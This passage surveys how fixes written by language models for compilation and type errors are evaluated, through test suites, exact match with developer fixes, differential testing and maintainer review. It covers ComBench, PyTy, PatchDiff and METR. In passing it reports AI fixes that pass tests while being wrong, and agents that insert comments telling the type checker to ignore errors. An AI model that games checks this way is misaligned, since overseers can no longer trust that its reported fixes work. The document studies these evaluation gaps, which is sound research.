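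They give 53 out of 500 as their rate of wrongful rejection. Wu and colleagues observe that this is the share of problems with faulty tests, not the share of correct fixes that the tests rejected. Those 53 problems are only 11% of the total, but their corrected tests account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. These problems may be especially hard to fix, or some tests may still follow the developer fix too closely. The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected fixes by type of error, but none of the categories they report covers a correct fix.

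Adding tests during repair has less predictable effects than adding them afterwards, because the tool may then propose different fixes. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which larger test suites reduced overfitting, but the tool also found fewer correct fixes because running the tests left less time for searching.

Researchers have also built tools that try to pick out the correct fixes among the plausible ones, for instance by running extra tests or by learning from past fixes. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, compared six of these tools with choosing at random. If *K* of *N* plausible fixes are correct and a developer reads *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one correct fix is

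*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. All five fixes to `balance` pass the old tests and two are correct, so reading two at random gives a chance of 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Reading three gives 90%.

Random selection did better than the tools in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool. The programs in this study already ran, but the likely reason should apply to compilation errors too. Repair tools often produce only a few different fixes for each fault, and earlier research that Williams and colleagues cite found a median of two. A filter can't save the developer much reading when there are so few fixes, and it does harm whenever it discards the only correct one. The calculation assumes that the developer will recognise a correct fix on sight.

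## Matching the fix the developer wrote

An evaluator who has the developer's fix can check whether the model's fix has exactly the same text, under a stated rule for which differences to ignore. A script can compare thousands of fixes in seconds, and two evaluators who use the same rule and the same developer fixes will get the same score.

### Four rules for a match

In `balance`, the developer wrote fix A, which adds an arm. Fix E changes an existing arm instead:

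```diff
Fix A
+ Status::Refunded => 0,

Fix E
- Status::Paid => 0,
+ Status::Paid | Status::Refunded => 0,
```

Evaluators have several rules to choose from:

- *Identical text* requires every character to agree. A model that wrote fix A with different indentation would fail.
- *Normalised text* ignores spacing and usually comments.
- *Same syntax tree* compares the structure that a parser builds from the code. This also ignores punctuation that has no effect, such as the optional comma after the last arm.
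- *Containment* requires the developer's edit to include every change in the model's edit. The developer may have changed other things too.

Fix E fails under all four rules, although it behaves exactly like fix A. Fixes B, C and D fail as well. In this example, exact match accepts no wrong fix but rejects one of the two right ones.

### Finding the developer's fix

The developer's fix covers more cases than a test, which checks only one. Fix A, for example, shows what a refunded customer owes at any price. But a project's history doesn't label which commits contain fixes, and those commits often include other changes.

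In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) measured how much other work was mixed into 3,498 bug-fixing commits from Java projects. These were bug fixes, so most of the programs presumably compiled and ran beforehand. Four people labelled each changed line, and a label counted if at least three of them agreed. Only 17% to 32% of all the changes helped to correct the bug, and much of the rest was to tests and documentation. In production code the share was 66% to 87%, but the labellers failed to agree on 14.3% of the lines there, so even careful readers can't always tell which lines are part of the fix.

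For compilation errors, the compiler can help find the commit that contains the developer's fix. Fu and colleagues took the first later commit that built successfully. Li and colleagues searched more widely for ComBench, their collection of C and C++ errors. They considered later commits on the same branch (a separate line of development), commits on other branches that were based on the failed version, and commits by the same author to the main branch. They preferred small commits close in time to the failed one, and discarded any that failed the project's automated checks or deleted the file containing the error. They kept only the remaining commits' changes to that file and to the header files it includes, which hold shared declarations.

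They then had to recreate the original failure, which may depend on the compiler version, the installed libraries and the build settings. They started from public copies of GitHub's build machines, installed what each project needed, and inferred the settings from job names such as "build (gcc, 13, mold)".

Li and colleagues extracted 4,960 compilation errors from the projects' logs but found a developer fix for only 417. Removing duplicates left 262, of which they could reproduce 200. The results therefore describe errors with traceable fixes, and these errors may not be typical.

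Cutting by file keeps unrelated changes that are in the same file as the fix. *PyTy* (Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel, 2024), which collected fixes for type errors in Python, cuts by blocks of changed lines instead. Its method applies half of a commit's blocks. If the error disappears and no new one appears, it discards the other half and repeats. It reduced one commit from four blocks to a single line that replaced the undefined name `basestring` with `object`. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the results and found that 94 were minimal and none were wrong.

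Which changes count as part of the fix depends on the check used to guide the cutting. Suppose the shop's developer added the arm for refunds and, in the same commit, stopped the program from sending payment reminders to refunded customers. The program compiles with only the arm added, so a method guided by the compiler could discard the reminder change. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a collection of 567 failures from Python projects, adds relevant changes back until the project's whole pipeline passes, including any tests. That would keep the reminder change if a test covered it.

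### What ComBench measured

ComBench's 200 errors come from LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers (105 errors), the database RocksDB (64), the encryption library OpenSSL (19) and Bitcoin's main software (12). Li and colleagues used three measures:

- *Compile success* means that the fix removes the error from the failing build and causes no new ones.
- *Semantic correctness* means that the fix does what the developer intended, according to experts who read it.
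- *Exact match* means that the fix compiles and that the developer's edit contains the model's, ignoring spacing and comments.

In the main set-up, each model had one attempt, plus a retry if its answer contained no usable edit. It received the compiler's messages, the failing file and every file that the developer's fix changed. Having those files is an advantage, because a programmer whose code has just broken doesn't know which files the fix will touch. Two models also worked as agents, starting from only the compiler's output and searching the project themselves.

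| Model | Compiled | Judged correct | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 146 | 82 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 114 | 68 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent | 131 | 84 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B as an agent | 74 | 38 | 20 |

These models are now well behind the best ones, but the gaps between the columns still show how the measures differ. The experts judged 64 of GPT-5's 146 compiling fixes (44%) and 43 of Gemini's 116 (37%) to be wrong.

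Exact match is much stricter still. It would have rejected at least 42 of GPT-5's 82 correct fixes (about half) and at least 25 of Gemini's 73 (about a third) because they differed from the developer's.

This difference changes the ranking of the models that had one attempt. GPT-5 comes first by compile success and by the experts' judgement, but third by exact match, behind Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's fixes may have followed the projects' conventions more closely, or it may have memorised more of their code. Gemini's lead is only eight errors in 200, so it could also be due to chance.

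The paper reports results for nine models with one attempt. Apart from GPT-5 and two small Qwen models, the models rank in the same order by exact match as by the experts' judgement. Exact match therefore seems useful for comparing models with little effort, as long as it isn't read as the share of good fixes.

### Fixes that compile and are wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the fixes that compiled but failed the experts' review into five kinds. They describe an example of the third and one that fits the fifth. The other examples here are invented:

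- *Broken contracts.* A function promises to return null if an order doesn't exist, and the fix makes it return an empty order.
- *Broken configuration boundaries.* Code for gift cards should be left out of some versions of the program, and the fix includes it in all of them.
- *Changed protocols or error handling.* The fix sends another program the wrong message when something fails.
- *Changed formulas for resources or policies.* The fix miscalculates how much memory a cache may use.
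- *Bypassed project code.* The fix uses a general-purpose component where the project has its own.

The example of changed error handling comes from OpenSSL. The code reported a failure with a constant that no longer existed, `PROV_R_FAILED_DURING_DERIVATION`. According to a comment beside it, the other party's public key was probably weak. GPT-5 replaced the constant with a generic one for internal errors. The developer rewrote the error handling to report a bad key share, which means that the other party sent an unsuitable key. With GPT-5's fix, the program compiles but sends a misleading alert to the other computer. This is the same kind of mistake as replacing `LED_BLUE` with `LED_RED`.

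The Bitcoin example is less clear-cut. The compiler reported that `std::span` was undeclared. GPT-5 included the standard C++ header `<span>`, while the developer included the project's own `<span.h>`. Li and colleagues judge GPT-5's fix wrong because it conflicts with the project's own data structures and could break other builds. These are good reasons to reject it, but they don't show that the program would misbehave when run. An evaluator interested only in behaviour might therefore have accepted some of the 64 rejected fixes.

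The experts' judgement has limits too. The paper's main results include 1,168 compiling fixes from large projects. Li and colleagues say that several experts took part in the inspection, but they don't report how often the experts agreed. The experts also judged intent by comparing each fix with the developer's, so a flaw in the developer's fix affects this measure as well as exact match.

### What the containment rule lets through

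Containment makes sense when the developer fix may still include unrelated changes. If the developer also renamed a variable in the same file, a model shouldn't have to predict the new name. But the rule doesn't allow a model to add anything to the developer's changes, so a correct fix fails if it includes a safety check the developer didn't write.

It also accepts incomplete fixes. Suppose the developer changed both `balance` and the payment reminders in the same file, so both changes stay in the developer fix. If a model adds only the arm, the program compiles and the model's edit is contained in the developer's. The edit therefore counts as an exact match, even though refunded customers still get reminders.

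Something like this probably happened in ComBench. On the OpenSSL errors, Qwen3-32B, run as an agent, produced five exact matches but only four fixes that the experts judged correct, so they must have judged at least one exact match wrong. Li and colleagues don't discuss the case. A partial fix is the most likely explanation, although an expert may have made a mistake.

### PyTy and the problem of spacing

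Chow and colleagues used exact match to judge fixes for errors reported by an optional Python type checker, which are not compilation errors. Their tool, PyTy, is a small neural network trained on developers' fixes. It proposed up to 50 fixes for each of 281 errors, and the type checker tested them in the order the network ranked them.

Within those 50 proposals, PyTy removed the error in 85.4% of cases and produced the developer's exact fix in 54.4%. The figures for its first proposal alone were 50.9% and 37.7%. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so these numbers are mainly useful for showing how the two measures compare.

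Two of the paper's examples show that exact match does not distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. In the first, a program stored a sequence of bytes in a variable declared as text. The developer passed the bytes straight to the function that needed them, while PyTy stored them in a new variable first. The function receives the same value either way. In the second, a program was meant to update a shared variable, `Bot`. The developer added a check that the new value had the right type. PyTy assigned the value to a new variable, `new_Bot`, which satisfied the type checker but meant that `Bot` never changed. Exact match rejects both of PyTy's fixes, although both pass the type checker.

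Chow and colleagues' rule ignores line breaks and the number of spaces, which is harmless in most languages but not in Python, where indentation matters. They also tested a version of PyTy that received no markers for indentation. Its first proposal counted as matching the developer's fix for 37.0% of the errors but removed only 17.8% of them. So for at least 19% of the errors, the proposal counted as an exact match but failed the type checker, presumably because the indentation was usually wrong. In the earlier example of receipts and archiving, this rule would treat the right and wrong versions as identical.

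### Several fixes may be right

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, measured how often a correct fix differs from the developer's. They collected 177 fixes by ten repair tools for bugs in Java programs that already ran. All 177 had been judged correct, but 45 of them, or 25%, differed from the developer's:

| Compared with the developer's fix | Number |
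|---|---|
| Same edit in the same place | 132 |
| Different edit in the same place | 33 |
| Same edit in a different place | 2 |
| Different edit in a different place | 10 |

In one of these cases, the developer deleted a check. The tool kept it but added a condition that could never be true at that point, so the check never took effect. In another, the tool's edit was 430 lines away from the developer's.

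The share of correct fixes that look different from the developer's is probably higher for today's models than the study found. The tools in the study mostly made small edits. Where a fix differed from the developer's in both place and content, the developer had changed 5.7 lines on average, compared with 2.3 where the fixes were identical. Wang and colleagues' correctness check also limits the variety. They asked 27 undergraduates, in groups of three, whether each of 174 fixes was equivalent to the developer's, and dropped the six that a majority rejected. A fix that behaved differently but acceptably would also have been dropped. In ComBench, where the edits were longer and the models more capable, at least half of GPT-5's correct fixes did not match the developer's, even under the looser containment rule.

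One ComBench program contained `a ? b`, a conditional expression missing its else branch. A model given one attempt rewrote it as `a && b`, while an agent completed it as `a ? b : false`. If `a` and `b` are both true-or-false values, the two fixes always give the same result, but at most one of them can match the developer's text.

Wu and colleagues cite the 45 fixes as evidence against using exact match to judge whether a fix is correct. Researchers often accept this point even when they use exact match themselves. Chow and colleagues say that exact match underestimates their tool, and *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), which tests tools that add types to Python code, says that it "can penalize valid alternative types".

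Matching works better as a first filter. An evaluator could accept the matches and send the rest to a test suite or a reviewer. For GPT-5's results on ComBench, that would leave 106 of the 146 compiling fixes to check. Evaluators can also run both versions of the program and compare what they do, and on that basis they would accept fix E.

### Developers make mistakes

A developer's fix can also be wrong. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating*, give an example from the build tool Meson. A developer changed a function to return two values instead of three but did not update its type annotation, which still listed three. The mistake lasted more than two years. With an existing type checker, Xue and colleagues found 25 such annotations in ten projects. Their own tool then proposed corrections, and the developers have confirmed 20 of them.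 An evaluator who used the Meson developer's original commit as the standard would have marked the correct annotation wrong.

A mistake like that could survive because Python ignores these labels when it runs a program. For compilation errors, the developer fix must at least compile, and ComBench also required it to pass the project's automated checks. These requirements rule out mistakes that the compiler or tests can detect, but a developer in a hurry could still write fix B.

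Evaluators can look for later corrections to the same lines. RustAssistant's researchers did this in effect by comparing fixes with each library's latest code.

The comparison leaves out some of the developers' choices. Li and colleagues excluded commits that deleted the file with the error, and Chow and colleagues excluded fixes that only deleted code or told the type checker to ignore the error. Most such changes are poor examples for a repair tool to follow. But sometimes a developer wants to delete an obsolete file, and one developer closed a fix that Chow and colleagues had proposed because the project preferred to suppress the warning. Researchers can't test whether a model recognises these cases using a collection that omits them.

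### The model may have seen the fix

Most developer fixes used in research are public, so a model may have been trained on them, as GPT-4 may have been on the fixes in RustAssistant's libraries. Memorization affects exact match more than the other measures, because a memorized file includes the developer's arbitrary choices, such as the name of a new variable. Wu and colleagues recommend treating memorization separately from overfitting to tests, because a memorized fix may be correct. When a model reproduces a memorized fix, its score overstates how well it would do on an error that nobody has fixed yet.

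Li and colleagues don't discuss whether models had seen the developers' fixes in training. Their method reduces that risk because it relies on build logs, which GitHub deletes after 90 days by default. The failures were therefore probably recent when Li and colleagues collected them, and a model trained earlier would not have seen the fixes. Models trained later may have seen them, so it is risky to compare today's models with GPT-5 on exact matches in ComBench.

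However, a model can fail to match the developer's fix even when the code is public. Chow and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on their Python errors, which came from popular repositories created by 2021, and its first answer matched the developer's fix for only 18.9% of them. Some of those fixes were very likely in its training data, but it evidently did not reproduce most of them.

The best remedy is to use errors that developers fixed after the model's training ended, or errors whose fixes were never published. A match on a detail that nobody could have inferred from the project, like the parameter `edit_only` that GPT-5.2 recalled in OpenAI's audit, is a warning sign that the model memorized the fix.

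### Newer models

Two 2026 studies of compilation errors used newer models, but neither scored them by exact match.

*Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 157 cases in which a library update stopped a Java project from compiling. The model writes a small program that edits the project, rather than editing it directly, so that other projects broken by the same update can reuse the program. The best combination of model and editing tool fixed 78.6% of the builds.

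That figure is a form of compile success. For one library, the model's program added a newly required argument, `new LoaderOptions()`, wherever the old code lacked it. This supplies the default options, but a successful build doesn't show whether the developer would have chosen others. Exact match would also be awkward to use, since the model writes a general rule and the developer edited one project.

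Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, compare proposed fixes with the developer's by function rather than by text because, they write, "literal similarity to a reference patch is not correctness". Three of them also worked on ComBench. The compile errors they study come from an internal build system, so the models had probably not seen the fixes. The researchers cut each developer fix down to the smallest part that still makes the code compile. A language model, Kimi K2.5, then decides whether the proposed fix is functionally equivalent to that part.

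They trained a model with 30 billion parameters and tested it on 400 errors. About 90% of its fixes compiled, but only 53% both compiled and were judged equivalent to the developer's. The gap is at least as wide as the one the experts found for GPT-5 on ComBench, although the errors and the judges differ. As in *CCrepairBench*, the judge's verdicts were also part of the training reward, so the 53% may be too high.

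## Behaving like the developer's fix

Fix E to `balance` fails every exact-match rule, although customers owe the same amounts under it as under the developer's fix A. An evaluator who compares what the two programs do, rather than their code, can accept both.

Two fixes are behaviourally equivalent if the repaired programs do the same thing on every valid input. That includes the values they return, the errors they stop with and the changes they make to files or stored data. Write *V* for the set of valid inputs, *P*(*x*) for what the program does on input *x* with the proposed fix, and *D*(*x*) for what it does with the developer's. The fixes are equivalent if

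*P*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) for every *x* in *V*

Developers often don't define which inputs are valid. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a field that stores a year as an integer. The developer may assume that the year is always positive without writing this down. If so, two fixes that behave differently only for the year −5 are equivalent for the developer's purposes.

An evaluator could settle the question for `balance` by trying every input. Three statuses and 2<sup>32</sup> possible prices make about 12.9 billion inputs, which a computer could try within minutes. Most programs have far too many inputs for this, and no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose one fix returns 0 immediately, and the other runs some program *Q* first and then returns 0. If *Q* has no other effects, the two fixes are equivalent exactly when *Q* eventually finishes. Alan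 Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

Proofs are still possible in particular cases, and anyone who reads fixes A and E can see that they agree. For the general case, *Agentic Code Reasoning* uses a weaker standard called equivalence modulo tests, under which two fixes are equivalent if each of the project's tests either passes for both or fails for both. An evaluator can check this by running the tests, but the standard is only as good as the tests. With the shop's two old tests, all five fixes to `balance` count as equivalent.

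### Running both versions

Differential testing looks for an input on which the two versions differ. It has four steps:

1. Generate inputs.
2. Run both versions on each input and record what they do.
3. Repeat the runs, and discard results that vary for unrelated reasons, such as the time of day.
4. Inspect the remaining differences and decide which of them are errors.

The developer's version supplies the expected results, so nobody has to work them out. The method suits compilation errors as well as any other kind, because only the two repaired versions have to run, and both compile.

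Here is what the five fixes to `balance` do on four inputs:

| Input | A (developer) | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, price 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paid, price 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunded, price 0 | 0 | 0 | stops | does not compile | 0 |
| Refunded, price 50 | 0 | 50 | stops | does not compile | 0 |

All five fixes look the same in tests without a refunded order, and exposing fix B also requires a price above zero. An evaluator who discards every test that fails to compile would also discard the evidence against fix D.

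The chance that the inputs include a refunded order depends on where they come from. If a generator picks one of the three statuses at random for each input, the probability that ten inputs all miss Refunded is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 2%. But if the evaluator replays the shop's stored orders, none will have that status, however many there are, because they all date from before it existed.

If a share *p* of the possible inputs reveals a difference, *n* random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If only one input in a million reveals it, a thousand random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time. A test's success therefore often depends on choosing the right input. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a method for adding tests to repair benchmarks, which exposed wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. In 36 of the 66 cases analysed, the new test succeeded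 because it used an input on which the right and wrong versions give different results.

### Random tests on Java fixes

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, used random inputs to test 638 fixes that 14 repair tools had produced for bugs in Java programs. The programs already ran, and all the fixes passed the developers' tests. Earlier researchers had read the fixes and judged 257 correct and 381 wrong.

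Two test generators ran the developer's version on random inputs and recorded its behaviour as the expected result. The researchers then ran each test three times on the developer's version and discarded the unstable ones, which left about 4.5 million. A proposed fix counted as wrong if it failed even one test, whether by returning a different value, raising an unexpected error or failing to raise an expected one.

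The tests caught 274 of the 381 fixes labelled wrong, or 72%. They caught only 9 of 37 in a project called Closure, whose functions need inputs with a complicated structure.

The tests also flagged 16 of the 257 fixes labelled correct. Ye and colleagues investigated all 16 and concluded that 10 were wrong. The researchers who had labelled them agreed. In two of those 10, a tool had inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, an error a reader could easily miss, and the program ran out of memory on some inputs.

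The other six alarms were false. Ye and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 6 in 257, or 2.3%, but 160 of the 257 fixes had the same text as the developer's apart from formatting and comments, so they could hardly have behaved differently. Among the other 97, the tests caught 10 wrong fixes and missed two, which the researchers later found by hand. The six false alarms were therefore among 85 correct fixes with different text, a rate of about 7%. This rate is more useful to an evaluator who has already accepted the exact matches and wants to check the rest.

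In the two fixes that the tests missed, a tool put a new check before an existing check for missing values instead of after it. The program therefore raised a different error when it received `null`, but none of the generated tests used `null` as an input.

### PatchDiff

Generating tests at random is harder in a large Python project, where a test may have to set up a database before it can call anything. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built PatchDiff, which has a language model write the tests. They applied it to 877 fixes that were written by three coding agents and had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. These programs also ran before they were fixed.

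PatchDiff runs the project's own tests and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. Developers usually have definite expectations about such functions, so a difference there is more likely to matter than one in an internal helper. For each function, PatchDiff gives the model both fixes and the surrounding code, and the model writes tests meant to pass with one fix and fail with the other.

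PatchDiff found differences in 56 of the 133 fixes that allowed a comparison, while two existing test generators found none. But the generators produced no tests for most of the fixes, so the comparison mainly shows how hard it is to get them working on such projects.

The researchers also ran all of each project's existing tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. The two checks caught mostly different fixes:

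| | Generated tests found a difference | No difference found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the wider developer tests | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passed the wider developer tests | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

All 68 fixes in the top row behave differently from the developer's, since they fail tests that the developer's fix passes, but PatchDiff found a difference in only 45 of them and missed the other 23. It probably missed differences among the other 594 fixes as well. GPT-4o mini, a small model even at the time, wrote PatchDiff's tests, so a current model would presumably find more differences.

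Wu and colleagues point out that PatchDiff's rule for unstable tests is stricter for one version than for the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps it if one version passes every run and the other fails at least once. Suppose two versions behave identically, but a test fails at random in 5% of runs. The chance that it passes 20 times in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The chance that it does so on only one of the two versions, and is therefore kept, is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%.

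Requiring 20 failures on the other side would remove almost all of them, but it would also hide real faults that appear only occasionally. The weakness may be small in practice. The researchers inspected a sample of the differences by hand and found two that came from invalid tests, both because of an improper input.

### From differences to an error rate

The sample contained 77 of the 260 fixes that behaved differently. The researchers judged 22 of them wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all 877 fixes were wrong. Counting those fixes as successes would have raised the agents' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (their abstract gives 6.2).

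The estimate can be reconstructed by applying the sample's error rate, 22 in 77, to all 260 fixes, which gives about 74 wrong ones. Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives 97, or 11% of 877. The researchers give a margin of about 9 percentage points for a sample of this size. Applied to the 22-in-77 rate, that margin would put the result anywhere from 8% to 14%.

The 51 undecided cases matter more, because the calculation counts none of them as wrong. If half were wrong, the estimate would rise to about 21%. The calculation also assumes that all 594 fixes that neither check flagged are right. The 11% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

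The sample also shows that behaving differently from the developer's fix is, by itself, weak evidence that a fix is wrong. Of the 66 inspected fixes that passed the wider developer tests, the researchers judged 11 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain, so an evaluator who counted every difference as an error would mostly be guessing. The other 11 wrong fixes had already failed those tests.

### Properties that no run shows

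Fixes can also differ when their behaviour is the same. Consider a sixth fix to `balance`, fix F:

```rust
match status {
    Status::Unpaid => price,
    _ => 0,
}
```

Fix F gives the same result as fix A on all 12.9 billion inputs, so no differential test can tell them apart. But fix F, like fix B, has a wildcard. If the developer later added a status called PartlyPaid, the wildcard would stop the compiler from reporting the missing arm, and customers who had paid only part of the price would owe nothing.

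Running a program also doesn't show who can use a function. Suppose the shop's code fails to compile because one part of it calls a function that is private to another part. In Rust, a model could mark the function `pub(crate)`, which makes it available within the project, or `pub`, which can make it available to outside programs too. The shop's program runs identically either way. But once other people's programs call the function, the developer can't rename it without breaking them. Outside callers also lose something when a fix removes the `const` keyword from a library function, as RustAssistant did in the case Deligiannis, Mehrotra and colleagues describe.

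An evaluator can catch some of these differences by comparing what the compiler does with each version. For `balance`, the evaluator can add a fourth status to both versions and check whether both still compile. For a library, the evaluator can compile the same small outside programs against each version. Both versions should also build under all the project's usual settings. Li and colleagues rejected one of GPT-5's fixes partly because it could break builds other than the one they had tested.

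*AgenticTyper* shows that comparing behaviour can't distinguish an error that an agent repaired from one it told the type checker to ignore. It checks that each edit leaves the resulting JavaScript unchanged, which is stronger evidence of unchanged behaviour than any number of tests, because identical code behaves identically on every input. In two company projects, which already ran, the agents cleared all 633 type errors under this check, but they left an average of 409 comments telling the type checker to ignore an error. The study classes 383 of these comments as necessary to keep the behaviour unchanged and 26 as avoidable.

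Fixes can also differ in speed and memory use at run time, which comparing their outputs does not detect. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared fixes by four models and the developers for 262 problems, using only fixes that passed the same tests. In up to 42% of the problems, the fixes differed measurably in speed or memory use. The models that solved the most problems tended to write slower fixes.

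### Errors and incidental choices

After finding a difference, an evaluator first needs to check whether the input could occur. One of Ye and colleagues' false alarms came from a test that set the required accuracy of a calculation to about −1,397. A negative accuracy is meaningless, and a person would have known not to try it, but the code did not rule it out.

Some differences on valid inputs are too small to matter. In another false alarm, the developer's version looked up a stored result and returned 15.104412573075516, while the proposed fix calculated the result and returned 15.104412573075518. Two more false alarms came from fixes that raised the right error from a different function.

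The developer's fix can also be worse than the proposed one. Ye and colleagues attribute the last two false alarms to limitations in the developers' fixes. In one, the proposed fix reported an illegal value that the developer's version silently ignored.

When a difference does matter, the program's earlier behaviour often shows which version is right. Sympy, a mathematics library, has a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated. In that mode, its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points. The developer corrected the check, while an agent's fix skipped it whenever the mode was on. When PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, the developer's version rejected it, as the library was always meant to, but the agent's version created it. Half of the 22 fixes that Wang, Pradel and Liu judged wrong had similarly broken something that used to work.

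The user's request can also show whether a fix is correct. Six of the 22 did only part of what the user had asked for. In one, a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn was supposed to accept any number between 0 and 1, but some values still caused an error.

In the 51 uncertain cases, the researchers found no such guide. In one, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure because it was linked to a drawing surface that Python can't save. An agent's fix dropped the link, so a reloaded figure didn't have it. The developer's fix also left the link out of the file but kept it available after reloading. The user had asked only for saving to work. The developer may have wanted reloaded figures to keep the link, or this may have been a side effect of how the fix was written.

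The uncertain share could well be larger for compilation errors. Wang, Pradel and Liu had a written request for every fix and an old version that ran. Someone judging a fix for a compilation error often has only the compiler's message and perhaps an earlier version that lacks the new feature. In `balance`, neither would show whether a difference in how refunds are handled is an error.

Whether a difference matters may also depend on code outside the program. Suppose another function turns each status into a word, and the developer writes "Refunded" where a model writes "Money returned". Either works if the word only appears on invoices, but the model's version breaks the shop's accounting software if that software searches for "Refunded". Differential testing would report the same difference in both cases, so deciding whether it matters requires knowing how the shop uses the word.

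## Review by developers and by language models

A reviewer who has worked on the shop's program may know that its accounting software searches for the word "Refunded". Neither the compiler nor a comparison of outputs would reveal that. Reviewers can draw on anything they know about a project, but they often disagree, partly because they may be answering different questions:

- Does the fix do what the author meant?
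- Does it meet the project's needs, such as being easy to change later?
- Would I merge it, meaning accept it into the project's code as it stands?

A decision to merge a fix is evidence of what the author meant only if the reviewer knew what that was. A maintainer (one of the people who decide what goes into a project) who had never heard of the refund policy might merge fix B, which is short, compiles and follows the compiler's advice. Fix F to `balance`, with the wildcard arm that returns 0, does what the author meant for every order the shop can have today, but a project that wants the compiler to report missing arms would be better off with fix A. A maintainer might merge fix F anyway because a release is due, or refuse fix A because it came without a test.

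### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of merge decisions on fixes to Python programs that already ran. METR asked four active maintainers to review proposed solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified much as they would in real life. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest.

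METR had maintainers review 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR also included 47 developer fixes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the developer fixes. METR treated this as the standard for a good change and divided the models' scores by it. If maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of the problems, for example, the adjusted score is

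34% / 68% = 50%

Every developer fix passes the benchmark's tests, so the test-based scores need no adjustment. On average, the merge scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed the tests, or about 58% after adjusting by dividing by 68%. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of such changes, after allowing for noise in their decisions.

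The division is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad change. Write *a* for the share of changes they accept, *s* for their chance of accepting a good change and *f* for their chance of accepting a bad one. If *g* is the share of changes that are good, then

*a* = *s* *g* + *f* (1 − *g*), so *g* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

METR's adjustment assumes that the maintainers accepted none of the bad changes (*f* = 0). If they accepted 10% of them, the same 34% would mean that only 24/58, or about 41%, of the changes were good. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

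Surprisingly, maintainers turned down a third of the fixes their own projects had merged. They rated the average developer fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of these fixes as at least 80% of the way there, so many of the refusals were probably about details. METR therefore repeated the comparison with a more lenient standard, counting a model's change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The models' scores were still only about half their test-based scores, so objections to details can't explain the whole gap.

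### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. These reasons were that the change failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being too wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first reason clearly means the change did not do what the user had asked.

The reasons for rejecting changes can show progress that the merge rate does not. Claude 4 Opus had a barely higher merge rate than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's change had only quality faults. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

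The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, it is impossible to tell whether their gaps reflect the strictness of the project or of the individual maintainer.

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems. They found that only one of the problems (3.7%) had a valid change that the tests had wrongly failed. METR had not chosen these changes at random, and with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found overly narrow tests far more often, though it looked at problems that its model had trouble solving. METR's check also suggests that maintainers rarely accept bad changes, at least those bad enough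 to fail a test.

METR doesn't claim the study shows that the models were incapable of writing mergeable changes, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old developer fixes. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers not to require tests with a change, which helped the models.

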